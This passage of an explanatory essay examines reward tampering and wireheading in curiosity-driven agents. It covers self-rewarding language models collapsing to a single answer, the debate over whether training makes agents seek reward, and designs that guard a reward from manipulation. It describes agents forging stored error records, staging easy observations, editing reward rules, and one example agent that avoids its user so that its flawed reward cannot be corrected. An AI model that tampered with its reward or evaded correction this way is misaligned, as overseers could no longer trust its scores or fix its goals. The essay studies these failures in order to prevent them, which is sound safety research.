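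Learning progress is harder to fake for long than a grade. A model that grades its own answers can give itself full marks every time, but a learning-progress agent is rewarded for the difference between two errors, so overwriting the latest error with zero would normally produce a reward only once. To keep getting rewards, the agent would have to overwrite the reward itself or, under a logarithmic measure such as LPM, record a false error that halved at every update, which would give a reward of 0.69 each time.

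### Models that reward their own agreement

A model can also drift away from correct answers when its reward looks much more reasonable than a self-awarded grade. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The most common final answer counted as correct, and every solution that reached it earned a reward of 1. Majority votes tend to be more accurate than single attempts, so at first this reward pushes the model toward correct answers.

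On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, the method initially worked about as well as training with the true answers. Accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 steps. Then accuracy collapsed, just as the reward suddenly rose. The model now wrote almost random text, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Giving one answer to everything produces perfect agreement, which earns the maximum reward.

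He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They compared a majority-vote reward with four confidence rewards, using a smaller model and the same collection of problems. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. With the most stable settings they could find, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution led to very short solutions, because each added word lowers the total. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

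Their explanation is that these rewards sharpen whatever the model already prefers. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for changing too much at once. If training ran to completion on one set of votes, the new probability would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% probability rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether or not it is correct. Each step of real training makes only part of this change. When He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on only three of them.

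Sharpening explains why the improvement stops but not why accuracy collapses. The theorem that He and colleagues derive from the formula assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. If so, accuracy on the training problems should level off at the accuracy of the model's original majority votes, which is normally higher than the model's starting accuracy. For accuracy to collapse, the majority answers have to get worse. An experiment by Shafayat and colleagues supports this. They collected the votes once, from the original model, and used them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good. The collapse therefore seems to come from letting the model change the answers it is rewarded for matching.

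Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models with extra mathematical training improved under majority voting, while a general model learning science improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting they tried. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed even though it also specialised in mathematics, so specialisation probably delays collapse rather than preventing it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, describes newer safeguards, including one that intervenes when correct answers begin to disappear from the votes. Even with these safeguards, the reward depends on the model's own answers.

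This is closer to reward gaming than to wireheading, because the agreement is real and the reward counts it correctly. The outcome also wouldn't last under a learning-progress reward, which would soon run out if every answer were the same. The timing of the collapse is more relevant to curious agents. For hundreds of steps, the self-computed reward worked nearly as well as one based on correct answers. It then rose during the collapse, so it didn't reveal the problem. Shafayat and colleagues could tell when to stop only by testing the model on problems with known answers, although 1% of the collection was enough. A short test of a learning-progress agent could similarly miss a later collapse.

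### Whether training makes an agent want reward

None of the studies discussed here directly tested whether an agent rewarded for learning progress would tamper with its score if it could. The agents of Hou and colleagues and of Mittal and Gupta, and the problem-setting teacher in SOAR, were rewarded for learning progress but had no way to tamper. EURISKO and the self-grading models could tamper with their scores, which measured something other than learning progress. A prediction about whether a learning-progress agent would tamper therefore depends on what one thinks training does to an agent.

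*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it and doesn't automatically make an agent think about reward. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, Turner doubts that it would, because its training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button. A clever robot might even avoid pressing it, since doing so could train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

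Turner considers the proofs that some reinforcement learning methods find the policy with the highest reward irrelevant to real agents, because they depend on thorough exploration. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself. He also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward, since training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies the reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make that their goal.

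Turner expects capable agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main motive. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't have it plan with a model of the world.

The self-grading experiment fits his account well. It provides no evidence that the models wanted reward, because strengthening a habit of giving high grades would have been enough to produce the result. H59 also fits, since it had no wants. But these cases make the account less reassuring, because they show that a system can manipulate its reward without caring about it if training reinforced the manipulation.

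#### The case for planning agents

An agent that chooses its actions by predicting how much reward each will bring is built to pursue reward. The simplified AIXI agent that abandoned its search and went straight to the sensor-modifying square was a planner of this kind.

The reply extends to agents whose designers didn't build in such a planner. Suppose the person with the button judges only by whether the floor looks clean. A robot that cares about binning rubbish will carry every piece to the bin, while one that understands the button will push some of it under the carpet and earn more in the same time. Training strengthens whatever earns more, so over a long period it should favour the robot that aims at the button. That robot's advantage would disappear only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is rare. The reply seems strongest for agents that already understand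 a lot about how people train them. It is weaker for simple agents, which may never try pushing rubbish under the carpet.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion, attributes to the pseudonymous writer Gwern the view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. One contributor argues that Turner's thesis fails even for model-free policy gradients because of meta-learning, in which training on many tasks produces an inner algorithm that does some learning of its own. An agent that faces a game with new rules every day would benefit from acquiring an inner algorithm that looks for whatever raises the score, because no narrower goal would be useful in all the games.

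### A curious agent that has never had the chance

Suppose a learning-progress agent has spent its training exploring a building, and then finds a terminal that lets it edit its record of past errors. On Turner's account, it should keep exploring, because training has strengthened its ways of finding things to learn but has never given it an interest in the record. On the opposing account, a planning agent with a good model of its own training should use the terminal as soon as it understands what the terminal does, even though it has never earned reward that way.

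A curious agent is a harder case for Turner than the rubbish robot, because its reward isn't tied to any one kind of object. Turner accepts that when an agent trains on many different tasks, all of them can strengthen its thoughts about reward, while each task strengthens only its own skills, but he adds that training selects equally for doing the rewarded activities. For a curious agent, the activity common to all the tasks is learning. An agent that came to care about learning itself would gain nothing from a forged record, much like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker.

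But the agent might use the terminal just out of curiosity, because it is new. Turner discusses a reward button that an agent might hit by accident early in training, and advises keeping it out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. That is difficult with an agent trained to try things whose effects it can't yet predict. If the agent's first edit happened to raise the reward, ordinary reinforcement would make another edit more likely, and the two accounts would then predict much the same behaviour.

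A fair test would therefore have to observe the agent before tampering has ever been rewarded. The experimenters could let it learn about two equally unfamiliar terminals without using either, one that edits the record of errors and one that changes the colour of a lamp. If Turner is right, the agent should show no preference for the first terminal, or should even avoid it. If the reply is right, a capable planner should go to it. EURISKO and the self-grading models can't settle the question, because they could manipulate their reward from the start and were rewarded as soon as they did.

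## Designs that keep the agent from controlling its own reward

Nobody can yet predict whether training will make a curious agent care about the reward itself, so designers may prefer an agent that gains nothing by manipulating its reward or has no way to do so. Researchers have proposed several designs with this aim, mostly for agents with a task such as winning at chess. These designs are harder to apply to learning progress, because that reward measures something inside the agent.

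### Valuing the world instead of the observations

The model-based utility proposed by Hibbard has two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the states of that model. It is usually unsure which states the world has been in, so it takes an average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Here h is the agent's history, q is the most probable model given that history, and z is a possible sequence of the model's internal states. The function u_q assigns a utility to each such sequence.

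In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment has a variable that we can picture as a lamp in another room. Every fourth step, the lamp is randomly set to on or off, and it stays that way until the next setting. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the lamp's state one step ahead. It sees the lamp through a sensor, but it can also set the sensor's reading itself.

In Hibbard's design, the points depend on the lamp. An agent that keeps watching is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875 points. An agent that keeps overwriting the reading can only guess, so it averages 0.5. If the points depended on the reading instead, the agent would make the reading match its guesses and score every time.

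The agent can infer that a lamp causes the sensor's reading. When it sets a false reading for a step or two and then stops, the old reading returns, so something outside the sensor must have preserved it.

Designers have to define the utility before the agent has learned its model, so they describe what they care about and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits the description. The agent may fail to find it. Hibbard also acknowledges that his examples are not a general proof. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without looking, so it would lose nothing by falsifying its observations.

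Learning progress has no equivalent of the lamp, because it is a fact about the agent's model rather than about anything the model describes. Designers could include the predictor in the model as another object and have the agent value states in which the predictor is accurate. But to judge that accuracy, the agent would have to compare the predictor with the real world, and its best account of the real world is the predictor itself. Observations normally provide an independent check, but a delusion box falsifies them.

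Hibbard's remarks about his own mind suggest a partial solution. When he watches a film, what he sees changes his model of make-believe worlds and not his model of the real one. A curious agent could keep similarly separate models and reward itself only for progress on the real-world model. Patterns from a delusion box would then earn no reward, provided that the agent recognised where they came from. A predictor that receives only pictures couldn't recognise their source. The separation also wouldn't exclude Yudkowsky's encrypting device, because that device is part of the real world.

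In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) suggests using Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility to motivate the agent only while it learns its model, then switching to its permanent, model-based utility. This keeps curiosity from becoming the agent's lifelong goal, but the model-based utility offers no protection during training, when the agent is pursuing the curiosity reward.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading, for example by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. A curious agent's model is likely to be least accurate at the start, when it has the most to learn.

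*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyses a version of Hibbard's idea in which the reward function reads the agent's beliefs directly. Suppose the predictor stores its belief about a door as two numbers, and the reward function takes the first as the probability that the door is open and the second as the probability that it is closed. If the predictor stores 0.9 and 0.1, and further training makes it store the same belief in the opposite order, the reward function will treat the door as probably closed. An agent that foresees such misreadings may have a reason to keep its predictor unchanged, even though a curious agent should keep updating it.

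If the agent plans as though its present predictor will stay the same, it has no reason to tamper with the predictor, but apparently no reason to teach it either, because a predictor that never changes makes no learning progress. A reward for information about particular facts, such as whether a door is open, could still work, since the agent can expect its beliefs about the door to change. These consequences for curious agents are inferences, and the paper leaves the motives that arise from intrinsic rewards to future work.

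### Treating the reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses its reward to learn what people want. A person or referee judges each state of the world by a true utility function, which the agent doesn't know. The agent receives this judgment as a reward, but it may be able to tamper with the signal before it arrives.

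The agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will receive reward r in state s, allowing for any tampering. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. Adding up C(u) for all the utility functions that give state s the value r yields C(r | s), the probability that an honest signal would be r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that it thinks the action could lead to. On average, choosing a permitted action then leaves its beliefs about the true utility unchanged, although the reward it actually receives can still teach it something. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. The decision to look shouldn't tell you that there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

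In their chess example, the agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without the restriction, the agent could lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function is consistent with that reward, so the agent would become certain that losing was good and value the result at 1.

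The restriction rules this out, because the agent would be certain of receiving 1 when an honest signal would be 1 with a probability of only 1/3. With an honest sensor, losing has an expected value of

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so the agent prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that a restricted agent values an action only by the states it leads to and by its current beliefs about utility. It therefore has nothing to gain from biasing the evidence, and designers don't have to list every form of tampering.

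Some false signals still pass the test. If the two utility functions were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would leave the probability of each reward unchanged. The agent would have no reason to swap them, but if it did so by accident, it would infer the wrong utility function.

In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. The restricted agent based its beliefs about utility on two states where the sensor was known to be accurate. Under most settings, only states with an accurate sensor passed its test. But both the proof and the experiment cover only a single action followed by a single reward. The proof also assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and it is an open question how to ensure this in a realistic agent.

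#### The true utility of curiosity

With learning progress, the designers already know the reward formula, so the agent doesn't have to discover anyone's opinion. We could treat what the predictor has really learned as the true utility, and the score as evidence of it. The restriction would then require the score to match the real learning. To check this, the agent would need an independent measure of what it had learned, and if it had one, it could use that measure as its reward.

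Everitt and Hutter provide a useful test for any proposed utility, which is that the state of the agent's sensors should not affect it directly, because otherwise the agent may value a delusion for its own sake. A utility based on improvement in predicting whatever the agent has just observed fails this test, since a delusion box that supplies easy patterns increases it. A utility based on how well the agent knows the building it is in would pass, but somebody still has to measure that knowledge.

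The method is a better fit if the reward is a person's opinion of what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that its designers want it to study doors and a 1/3 chance that they want it to study floor tiles. An unrestricted agent could study the tiles, rig the designers' answer to be "well done" and conclude that they had wanted tiles. A restricted agent would study the doors if both subjects took the same effort. However, a reward based on a person's opinion is extrinsic. That opinion would filter out what isn't worth learning, but it wouldn't protect the measurement of progress.

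*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also relies on the agent's uncertainty about its reward. The agent considers its most probable theories of the world and chooses the plan with the best worst case. Suppose reward is the number typed at a keyboard under one theory and the operators' satisfaction under another. Seizing the keyboard might be worth 1 under the first and 0.1 under the second, while honest work is worth 0.7 under both. A pessimistic agent would do the honest work, because the worst case is 0.7 rather than 0.1.

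Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is informal and inconclusive. It is also a poor fit for curiosity, because an agent that knows its own reward formula has no doubt of this kind, and pessimism discourages exploration so strongly that the agent needs a mentor to explore for it.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

An agent that can edit its reward function has a motive to do so if it expects the edited version to score its later actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines a remedy that it credits to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. The agent scores every future it imagines with the reward function it has now. If k is the present step, S_t is the state at a future step t, and Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at that step, the two ways of valuing a plan are

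ordinary agent: Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

agent judging by its present function: Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Suppose a curious agent gets one point per bit of learning progress but can edit the rule to give itself 1,000 points per step. Over the next four steps, it can either study a pattern and earn 0.9 points, or make the edit and sit still. An ordinary agent that understood this would value the edit at about 4,000 points, but an agent that judges by its present rule would value it at zero, because sitting still would not improve its predictor.

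Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite its own utility function won't do so if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes itself only for a strict improvement, and runs a program that the environment can't read or alter.

This design could make an agent resist correction by its designers. In an example from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent on a grid starts with a reward function that mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and a user will correct the mistake if the agent passes by. An ordinary agent changes the reward function so that it gets a reward for both. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees that the correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.

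The remedy is for the agent to plan as though its current reward function will also guide its later choices. It then has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds. Designers would probably want this version if they had to stop a curious agent from studying wallpaper forever. However, the agent also won't protect its reward function from accidental changes.

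#### False data under an honest rule

Having an agent judge its options by its present reward function protects the formula but not its inputs. Suppose the reward is the old error minus the new one, and both errors are 0.1. If the agent changes the record of the old error to 0.9, the unchanged formula gives a reward of 0.8. The formula also rewards easy lessons from a delusion box and, if it ignores increases in error, forgetting and relearning.

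*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats false inputs as a separate problem. An agent tampers with its inputs if it changes how they relate to the relevant features of the world by more than its designers intended. Turning a camera is acceptable, but taping a picture of a diamond to the lens is tampering. The distinction depends on which features are relevant, and an agent whose only goal is to learn has difficulty identifying them.

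One possible solution is a reward function that reads the agent's full history and withholds reward for actions that produce false inputs. Such a function exists in principle for any task that some fixed policy can reliably perform, since it could reward only that policy. But designers who knew the policy could install it directly and wouldn't need a learning agent. Schmidhuber's formula already reads the full history, including the actions, but uses it only to count bits.

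The method also requires an agent that plans by simulating the future. It wouldn't restrain simpler learners such as Africa and Ting's self-grading models, so designers would have to prevent those learners from controlling the reward function.

### Moving the scorer out of reach

The most direct remedy is to keep the stored history, the test questions and the scoring program in a separate process that the agent can't write to. The agent submits its predictor, and the process returns only a score. New observations go into the history automatically. The process can also keep the old predictor and test both versions on the same data, so the agent can't rig the comparison. Lenat's protected level of code in EURISKO was an early version of this idea, and the sealed-audit theorem assumes a barrier like this.

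*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* argues that isolation and encryption are unlikely to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, and recommends removing the motive to tamper instead. For a curious agent, combining barriers with removing the motive seems best. A barrier prevents a simple learner from accidentally discovering an edit that increases its reward, and judging plans by the current reward rule gives a capable planner less reason to attack the barrier.

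Giving the scorer its own camera can make tampering a bigger problem, because the agent can then falsify the scorer's picture without losing its own view. With a shared camera, an agent that falsifies the picture also loses information it may need. Testing the agent on a fixed set of stored questions avoids this problem because the scorer doesn't need a live view of the world.

Even a perfect, tamper-proof record of observations doesn't stop the agent from staging what it observes. If the camera writes directly to the protected history, the agent can still print 1,000 easy patterns and hold them up to the camera one at a time.

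The record also contains the agent's actions, so the scorer might detect the staging. But as with self-made puzzles, banning it would also rule out experiments. Testing the predictor on things the agent didn't help produce is a better check, though it again requires questions from someone else.

If people keep adding questions to the audit, the agent can gain by influencing what they add. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses a remedy for a similar problem, which is to have the agent pursue the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For the audit, this would mean counting only the questions that people would have added if the agent had followed that policy. The agent couldn't gain by steering people towards easy questions, but it would also get no credit for answering questions that people added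 because of its discoveries. Someone would also have to estimate what people would have asked, which could take a lot of work.

The table compares these designs with two remedies from earlier sections, the sealed audit and filters for what is worth learning, on the three things a learning-progress agent might manipulate.

| Remedy | Data | Predictor | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based utility | Removes the gain from false observations of a named outside state, but learning progress has no such state | May discourage the agent from changing its predictor at all | Gives the agent no reason to rewrite its utility function, under Hibbard's assumptions |
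| Value reinforcement learning | Doesn't cover false or staged observations | Doesn't cover forgetting and relearning | Removes the gain from biased rewards, but needs a judge outside the agent |
| Judging by the present reward function | Leaves delusion boxes and staging open | Allows forgetting and relearning if the rule ignores losses | Removes a planner's motive to edit the rule, but not to forge the stored errors |
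| Separate scorer and history | Prevents changes to the record, but not staging | Allows a fair comparison of old and new versions, if the rule makes one | Prevents tampering for as long as the barrier holds |
| Signed score on a sealed audit | Gives no lasting reward for staged data unless they improve the answers | Cancels the gain from forgetting and relearning, if the agent doesn't discount | Limits false progress, but assumes that the agent can't alter the audit |
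| Filter for what is worth learning | Excludes some trivial data, but the agent may be able to mislead the filter | Doesn't cover forgetting and relearning | Doesn't prevent tampering, and adds another component to protect |
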